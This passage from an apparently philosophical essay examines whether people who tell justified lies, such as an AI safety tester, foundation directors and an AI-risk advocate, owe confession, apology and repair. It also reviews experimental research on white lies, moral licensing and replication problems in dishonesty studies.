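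However, de Wijze ties tragic remorse to other people's evil, and managers who refuse a tester more time may only be impatient. Nick and de Wijze mention a plainer description by Phillips and Price, "remorse without repudiation", which seems to fit the insider, the directors and the advocate better. They can be sorry for wronging people without wishing they had chosen differently.

De Wijze thinks this feeling should lead a person to explain herself to those she wronged and repair what she can. Nick (2019) similarly argues that the feeling helps people understand what morality requires of them. But an insider who felt nothing would still owe her managers the same correction.

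### Apology, repair and resignation

Stephen Garvey describes four steps by which an ordinary wrongdoer can make amends: repentance, apology, reparation and penance. De Wijze points out that only penance stays the same when the act was right. Ordinary repentance includes a resolve never to do it again, and in an ordinary apology the wrongdoer disowns what she did. A person with dirty hands can admit that she violated something important, but she can't sincerely repent or apologize in these ways, because she should do the same thing if the same situation arose again.

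Apologizing for something one would do again is a worse problem for a liar than for most people. Suppose the insider tells her managers, "I lied to you, I wronged you, and I would do it again." They have an honest apology and a good reason to doubt her next estimate. She could reassure them by promising never to lie again, but if she didn't mean it, she would be deceiving them again. The best she can do is tell them as exactly as possible when she would lie, and let someone else check her estimates from then on.

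Reparation, the duty that Nozick thought might remain, raises fewer puzzles. De Wijze separates the material harm, which the insider's company could measure in money, from the moral wrong. The insider could not repay two months of lost sales from her salary. But she also deprived her managers of accurate information, which she can still give them. A liar who confesses the truth therefore also makes a large part of the repair.

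She may also have to give up her job. De Wijze lists removal from office and resignation among the possible penalties for public figures, along with criminal trials, lost elections and social ostracism. He says any penalty should be proportionate and never cruel, and should allow more discretion than ordinary punishment does. A quiet resignation would not be enough for the insider, because her managers would go on planning tests around the false figure and she would have avoided their questions. She should tell them first and let them decide whether she stays.

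### The dispute about punishment

The philosophers Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels both believe that people can get dirty hands, but think it is wrong to punish them for it. According to de Wijze, Levy's *Punishing the dirty* (2006) rejects the two most familiar reasons for punishment. One is that punishment has good effects. Levy replies that anyone who accepts this reason must judge everything by its effects, and then a necessary lie was never wrong. That seems too quick, since a person can think that good effects justify a prison sentence without thinking that they justify everything. De Wijze objects more simply that punishment usually aims to change how someone behaves, and we would want a person who told a necessary lie to do the same again.

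Others would punish the person who lied because wrongdoers deserve it. Levy answers that wrongdoers deserve punishment only if they are to blame, and that a person is not to blame if she could not have avoided blame. Meisels adds that punishing someone for doing what we would have wanted her to do is "simply wrong", because it amounts to punishing the innocent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further difficulties. If all citizens share a leader's dirty hands, it is hypocritical to shame the leader while everyone else celebrates the result. And Walzer himself says that we cannot punish a politician without dirtying our own hands. If so, we should be punished for punishing him, then for punishing ourselves, and so on without end.

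De Wijze agrees that the usual justifications fail, but he offers three others. Public punishment lets a person atone and return to good standing in her community, which he calls catharsis. By accepting punishment, she also shows that she understands the evil her victim suffered, even if the victim helped to cause the situation. Finally, he argues that people can deserve punishment for harm they caused without being to blame for it. His example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. When he found out, he blinded himself and went into exile.

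The reasoning behind the Oedipus example would also justify punishing the careful lorry driver, and it would be monstrous to send him to prison. Catharsis explains why the insider might want a penalty, but not why anyone may impose one on her if she doesn't. De Wijze's point about the victim is the most persuasive, though the insider could show her managers the same understanding by confessing and helping to repair their plans.

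Levy's argument is also weaker in her case because it works only if she would have been to blame whatever she did, and she could have answered her managers truthfully, which would probably have wronged nobody. Meisels's argument might still rule out punishment by the people she saved, since they would be punishing her for something they were glad of, but it does not rule out punishment by her managers, who never wanted her to lie to them.

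Her managers can move her to other work or dismiss her without deciding what she deserves, because they need a tester whose estimates they can believe.

Some philosophers would rather forgive than punish. Cristina Roadevin proposes "no-fault forgiveness", in which the forgiver disapproves of the act but recognizes the good it did. Peter Digeser worries that forgiveness would make it too easy for politicians to pass off immoral acts as necessary. The more practical problem for the insider is that only the people she deceived can forgive her for deceiving them, even if the people she saved are grateful.

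### Sharing the cost

De Wijze thinks that people should help to compensate the victims of wrongs done on their behalf. He considers citizens accessories to their leaders' dirty hands, with a duty to contribute to the victims' reparations, although the leader is more responsible because she made the choice. Levy also wants society to compensate the victims, in the name of everyone who shares responsibility. According to Nick and de Wijze, Nikolas Kirby disagrees that citizens share the guilt, and argues that democratic authorisation leaves their hands clean.

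Nobody authorised the insider, so the public is not her accessory, but people can owe money for a benefit without sharing any guilt. If a stranger stole a boat to save a child and damaged it, the child's parents might well feel that they should pay for the repairs. Similarly, the public could fairly help to cover what the delay cost the company. It probably never would, because people would have to believe that a disaster would otherwise have happened, partly on the word of someone who had just admitted lying. They could also reply that the company gained most by not releasing a dangerous model.

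Anyone who knew about a deception and approved it is partly responsible for it. If some of the foundation's donors encouraged the directors to hide the funding, those donors should share the cost of putting it right, but donors who knew nothing should not have to.

### When the truth would undo the good

A leader who ordered torture to find bombs in apartment buildings can admit it afterward without putting the residents back in danger. If the advocate admits her lie, the legislator may withdraw his support and the law may fall. But as long as she stays silent, he goes on trusting her on false terms, so waiting adds to the wrong.

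Politicians face a version of this problem, and Richard Bellamy thinks they should wear "clean gloves", meaning they should not admit to dirty hands. He argues that liberal democracy always falls short of its ideals, and that citizens need to go on believing in it anyway. Dennis Thompson says leaders who hide what they did have "doubly dirty hands", because they have also prevented citizens from holding them to account. In *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, De Wijze accepts that leaders often have to act secretly or too fast to consult anyone, but says that in a democracy they must justify the decision to the public afterwards.

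The advocate could adapt Bellamy's argument. If she confesses, legislators may stop trusting honest campaigners who warn them about AI. That harm is real, but the campaigners would suffer more if a journalist exposed her. The same argument would also excuse hiding any misdeed by anyone who works on AI risk.

She might wait to confess until the danger has passed. That works for a hostage rescue, but the danger from AI may have no clear end, and the truth becomes less useful to the legislator the longer she waits. Suppose she plans to tell him in five years, and he has a 15% chance of leaving office each year. The chance that he will still be there to reconsider his vote is 0.85^5, or about 44%, so she would probably be telling him too late for him to act on it.

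A better rule is to confess as soon as the lie has achieved its purpose. The insider wanted two months for the testers and can confess once they have used them, because nobody can take that time back. The advocate wanted a vote. If she confesses to the legislator after it, he may work to repeal the law, so she will be tempted to stay silent. But even if she had to lie in March, she would need a new argument for staying silent in December, and by then he might support the law for its own sake.

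Another possible safeguard is a dated record. On the day of the lie, the insider could write down her real estimate, her reasons and her evidence, and give the document to a lawyer with instructions to send it to her managers on a fixed date. This would make it hard for her to invent a nobler motive later, and would stop her from postponing the confession. The safeguard works only if she cannot withdraw the document whenever she likes.

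Even a record she cannot withdraw leaves problems. Her managers remain deceived until the date arrives, and they have no say in choosing it. The person who holds the document knows about the deception and helps conceal it, unless he refuses or tells the managers. He might also leak the document. The managers could learn from it that she was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about whether a lie is necessary.

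She could instead confess immediately, and in confidence, to someone with authority over her managers, such as a company director. The director could then end the deception if he thought it unjustified, which a lawyer holding an envelope could not. But if the company has a director who would listen to her and keep the delay in place, she could have gone to him before she lied, so her lie was probably unnecessary.

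None of these arrangements removes the conflict, but all of them leave room for some limits on what a liar may do while she waits. She should not tell further lies to protect the original one unless those are necessary too, and she should not use the original lie to win a promotion or a grant. If someone is about to rely on the lie in a way she did not foresee, she should correct him, even if that exposes her.

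### What each of the three should do

These lists assume that the lies were necessary. If they were not, the insider, the directors and the advocate should tell the truth at once.

The insider owes most of what she owes to her managers:

- On the day she gives the false estimate, she should write the dated record and arrange for her managers to receive it at the end of the third month.
- During the test she should use the extra time for the purpose that justified it. If she finds a fault early, she should report it immediately and stop pretending that the test needs three months. If the delay threatens something else that matters, such as another team's safety project, she should tell whoever is about to cancel it.
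- At the end of the third month, before her managers decide about the release, she should tell them herself. If the test has found a fault, she should first ask a colleague to confirm it, so that they cannot dismiss the finding as another lie.
- Afterwards she should apologise, offer to resign and help them to correct any plans they based on her figure. Anyone else to whom she gave the false date should get an explanation too.

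The directors deceived many more people, and they have more money with which to put things right:

- They should tell the group's volunteers first, as soon as the legislature has voted, because the volunteers gave their time and reputations to something they may have misunderstood. They can then leave before reporters start to call.
- Within days, and before the group comments on any other bill, the directors should publish the amounts and dates of their payments. They should send this information directly to every legislator the group lobbied.
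- If legislators want to reconsider the law, the directors should not use the group to resist them. They can defend the law under their own names, and they should offer to pay for a review by people whom the legislature chooses.
- The directors who approved the secrecy should then give up their seats, since donors and grantees also need to be able to believe what the foundation tells them.

The advocate has the shortest list, but she may find it the hardest to carry out, because she has to face one particular man:

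- If the legislator is about to tell his colleagues that even campaigners like her do not fear extinction, she should stop him, even before the vote.
- After the vote, and before he next asks for her advice, she should tell him in person that she was afraid of extinction when she said she was not. She should not ask him to keep this secret to protect the law.
- She should offer to explain it herself to any colleagues who voted on his word, so that they do not think he misled them.
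- If he no longer wants to deal with her, she should ask her organisation to send someone else.
- From then on she should say publicly what she fears.

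## Whether accepting dirty hands makes people lie less or more

If the insider believed that lying to her managers would oblige her to confess, apologise and offer to resign, she might honestly ask them for more time instead. But she might also conclude that anyone willing to do all that must be acting nobly, and lie with more confidence. Defenders of the dirty hands idea generally expect people who accept it to lie less, while critics expect them to think better of themselves for lying.

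### The two predictions

Bernard Williams, quoted in *Seductions of Power* (Hall 2026), thought that only politicians who recognise the moral cost of a dirty-handed act "have much chance of not doing it when it is not necessary". Someone who thinks even a justified lie wrongs the person deceived has a reason to look hard for an honest alternative. R. M. Hare expected guilt to have a similar effect, though he thought the guilt would be mistaken.

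Hall thinks the idea of dirty hands is more likely to make leaders irresponsible. He calls it "seductive" because it presents the leader as a kind of martyr who ruins himself for everyone else. Weber had already warned that vanity makes politicians too ready to use power. Hall adds the writer Ariel Dorfman's observation that torturers usually see themselves as patriots who endure some sleepless nights for the common good. For such people, feeling guilty may be part of the attraction. Hall is writing about violence ordered by powerful politicians, but a campaigner could also enjoy thinking that she had given up her honesty for humanity.

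Both predictions could be true, because they apply to people who start with different views. Someone who agreed with Kai Nielsen that justified lies are innocent might lie less after coming to believe in dirty hands, while someone who had thought lying was never justified might lie more, because she would now allow an exception.

No published experiment seems to have changed people's beliefs about dirty hands and then counted their lies, but existing experiments test some of the assumptions behind each prediction.

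### Lies that help other people

The critics assume that people lie more readily when they can say it is for someone else's good. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) studied lies that would benefit both the liar and the person deceived. A "sender" learned that a die had come up 2 and reported a number to a "receiver", who then picked a number. If the receiver picked 2, each got $20. Otherwise, each got $30. Only the sender knew these payoffs, so both would gain if the sender lied and the receiver believed it, but 35% of senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying even when nobody loses by it.

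Vanberg (2015), in *Who never tells a lie?*, gives another explanation, which is that the instructions were confusing and that a sender who expected the receiver to ignore the message had good reason to tell the truth. Vanberg ran a clearer version with 36 students in Germany, who all knew that both players would get the same payment. Senders lied in all 72 cases where a false message would raise both payments from 6 to 12 euros if the receiver believed it. A second version with 40 people gave the same result whenever the receiver had promised to follow the message.

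Other experiments have found otherwise. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* reviews several, most of which found some reluctance to tell lies that help both people. Its own coin-tossing experiment, in Britain and China, found that people would exaggerate slightly but were very reluctant to tell the lie that paid most. They were about as willing to tell a selfish lie that harmed someone as one that helped both people, which is hard for the critics to explain.

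Vanberg's result suggests that a clear enough benefit can completely remove people's hesitation to lie. But the person deceived in his experiment gained six euros and would probably have been grateful for the lie, whereas the insider's managers would get a delay they did not want. The lies in these experiments are among the least likely to leave any wrong behind, so they are weak evidence about lies that would.

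### Whether lying gets easier

The defenders' argument depends on guilt continuing to restrain people after their first lie, but guilt may fade. Some evidence suggests that unpleasant feelings do restrain people. In one older experiment, students who took a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as students who took a placebo.

In 2016 Neil Garrett and colleagues asked 55 people to advise a partner, who was really working for the researchers, on how much money was in a series of jars of pennies. The researchers varied who would gain if the advice was too high. When the adviser gained and the partner lost, people exaggerated by about £7 on average. When both gained, they exaggerated by nearly £13. In both situations the exaggerations grew over 60 rounds. The growth was modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations if one works it out from the published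 statistics. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped only the partner did not reliably grow. Among 25 people whose brains were scanned in the main experiment, activity in areas linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, weakened as the self-serving lies continued. A sharper drop predicted a bigger increase in dishonesty on the next decision.

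The advocate's lie would help her cause and save her from looking like a crank. In Garrett's experiment, lies with mixed motives like hers were the largest, and they grew over time. This suggests that guilt may not limit her to one lie. However, a weaker response in the amygdala doesn't necessarily mean less guilt, and some participants may have lied more because they noticed that nobody was checking.

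In a pilot experiment reported in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) asked 36 students which side of a box contained more dots, but paid them ten times as much for answering "right" as for "left". By the end, 19 of them were giving the better-paid answer every time, whatever they saw. These students also answered faster once they had started doing this, as if they had stopped thinking about it.

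Dishonesty does not always grow over time, though. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, it tended to decline slightly. The researchers suggested that the results might differ because they paid for every correct round, while Garrett's team paid for one round chosen at random.

None of these people had to admit a lie or make amends before telling the next one, and a defender of dirty hands could reasonably say that requirement was what was missing.

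### Moral licensing

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. If licensing is real, people who work to prevent a catastrophe might be especially prone to it. Walzer's view that accepting guilt shows a politician is still a good man could strengthen the effect, since a liar might treat her guilt as proof of her good character and then lie more freely.

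In the best-known experiment, from 2001, people who had a chance to reject prejudiced statements were later more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but a large replication across many laboratories found only 0.15, according to *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). Another, preregistered replication found no reliable evidence of the effect (*No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2024).

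The wider research has held up badly too. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. Kuper and Bott corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and got either 0.18 or slightly less than zero, depending on the method. Blanken had also tried three times to replicate another well-known licensing experiment. Even the third attempt, with 940 participants, failed, according to FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*.

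In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) picked studies at random and repeated the experiments online with two and a half times as many people. Of 25 findings, two showed moral licensing, five showed the opposite, and 18 showed no clear effect. In the original studies, 73% of the findings had shown licensing.

The online failures may have occurred because nobody was observing the participants. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when somebody was observing the participants and almost exactly zero when nobody was. If observation explains the difference, licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience, and it would matter more for a lie that the advocate's colleagues know about and approve of than for one she keeps to herself.

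*A Spillover Effect of Altruistic Cheating* (Halevy, Hochman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to the critics' worry. People who first cheated to benefit someone else later cheated more for themselves than people who had first cheated for themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers took away the altruistic justification afterwards.

Critics can use this result to argue that a noble lie makes ordinary lies easier. Defenders can reply that the justification for the noble lie has this effect, and that their view weakens that justification by insisting that the lie was still wrong. But defenders also hold that the lie was the right thing to do, and a person might remember only that part. The finding is recent, and many findings in its field have failed to replicate, so neither side should rely on it heavily.

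Ferguson and colleagues also studied what people do after behaving badly. Across 132 results from 14,443 people, those who had done something wrong, or had recalled or imagined doing so, did more good afterwards, with an effect of 0.27. This supports the defenders' belief that people who feel they have done wrong want to make up for it. However, the effect was reliable only when researchers measured good deeds, such as giving to charity, and not when they measured whether people held back from further bad acts. If the insider behaved like these participants, her guilt about one false estimate might lead her to give to charity without making her next estimate any more honest.

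### Problems with research on dishonesty

Many published findings about dishonesty are unreliable. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that about 38% of the significant ones would replicate. Of the 61 articles with more than one result, 11 had results too consistent to believe.

A famous 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. This would have supported the defenders' case, since it implied that a timely reminder of a moral rule could prevent lies. Some government agencies changed their forms because of it. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including the 2012 paper's authors, tried to reproduce the result in six experiments with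 almost 5,800 people and found no effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers reported evidence that some of its data had been fabricated.

Dan Ariely co-wrote the retracted paper and the penny-jar and dots studies. He has denied fabricating data. Those two studies and the other experiments described here have no known retractions. But the penny-jar and dots studies used small samples, and an independent team should repeat them before anyone bases a policy on them.

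### Whether people want leaders who overcome their scruples

Walzer thought voters should want a candidate who has scruples about a dishonest deal and makes it anyway. If voters do want this, leaders have little to fear from admitting that their hands are dirty.

The largest relevant study suggests that such leaders would lose some trust. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) asked people in 22 countries about leaders who faced dilemmas in the COVID-19 pandemic. The journal accepted their plan before they had results, so publication did not depend on what they found.

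Everett and colleagues distinguished willingness to harm some people to save more from equal concern for everyone's welfare, two parts of utilitarian thinking that people often treat as one. Their 23,929 participants trusted leaders less when they accepted the harm and more when they showed impartial concern. The dilemmas were about sacrificing people's interests rather than lying to them. Still, an advocate who says that every life matters equally might gain people's trust, then lose it when they learn that she deceived someone to protect those lives.

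*Too crooked to be good*, a survey experiment closer to the ward boss case, asked citizens about politicians who broke the law to improve life in their community. People preferred a politician who obeyed the law, even when the community did less well as a result, but they were more forgiving of lawbreakers who gained nothing personally. This fits Walzer's view that a decent motive matters, but it doesn't support his view that people should hope the candidate makes the deal.

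PsyPost's *Politics really is making bastards of us all* reports that people more committed to their own party were more tolerant of politicians who behaved immorally. Colleagues who share the advocate's fears may therefore be poor judges of whether her lie was acceptable.

Walzer was making a claim about what people should want, so these studies don't refute him. A voter might trust a leader less after an ugly decision and still be right to have wanted him in office. The studies leave open whether a leader who visibly struggled with the decision would do better than one who found it easy. But they give the insider no reason to expect that her managers will admire her scruples when they find out about the lie.

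### From students to safety testers

Most of these experiments involved students or people recruited online, who could earn a few dollars by lying about dice, dots or pennies. They would probably never meet the people they deceived, and nobody's safety depended on what they reported. The insider is deceiving people she works with every day, about a subject they trust her to know well, and she believes lives are at stake.

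It is hard to know whether an advocate would lie more or less readily than students in laboratory experiments. She has a far stronger justification than any of them, which might make lying easier, but she also has a career to lose and professional habits of accuracy, which might make it harder. Effect sizes are especially unlikely to carry over, so a laboratory effect of 0.3 standard deviations is not a reliable estimate of how much an advocate's lying would increase.

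The experiments are more useful as reasons to doubt confident predictions. They don't justify defenders in assuming that guilt about one lie will prevent another, or critics in citing moral licensing as an established fact. Yudkowsky's advice to distrust one's own reasoning when it favours breaking a rule does not depend on either side being right.

### A study that would test both predictions

A direct test would change what people believe about justified lies and then give them a reason to lie. Researchers could recruit people whose jobs involve giving advice that others rely on, such as software testers, auditors, drug-safety officers and lobbyists, including as many people from AI companies and campaigns as possible. They would assign them at random to one of four workshops:

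- One would teach that a justified lie still wrongs the person deceived, who should get a confession and repair.
- Another would teach that a justified lie leaves no wrong behind.
- A third would teach that people in such jobs should never lie to those who rely on them.
- The last would cover an unrelated subject, for comparison.

Two weeks later, everyone would take part in a simulated job. Each participant would test a product and tell a manager, played by another participant, how much time the work needed. Extra time would cost the manager money but trigger a real donation to a charity that saves lives. In some rounds, the manager would agree to an honest request for more time, and in others would already have refused. In some rounds, the tester would also earn a bonus for a delay. At the end, testers could confess to the manager, though doing so would leave them worse off.

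The defenders should expect people from the dirty hands workshop to confess more and lie less than people who were taught that justified lies are innocent. The difference in lying should be largest when an honest request would work. The critics should expect people from the dirty hands workshop to lie more than the third and fourth groups, and to start by lying for the charity and later lie for the bonus.

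If 30% of one group lied and 20% of another did, the study would need about 290 people in each of its four groups, or 1,160 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should publish their plan beforehand and let an independent team hold the raw data. They should also check whether the workshops changed anyone's mind, since a single afternoon may not be enough.

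Even this study could not make participants believe humanity was in danger, but it could compare people who already fear an AI catastrophe with people who don't. If the dirty hands group lied less than the group that considered justified lies innocent, but more than the group that ruled out lying, the defenders and the critics would each be right about some people. An organisation would then need to find out what its staff believed about lying before deciding whether to teach them about dirty hands.
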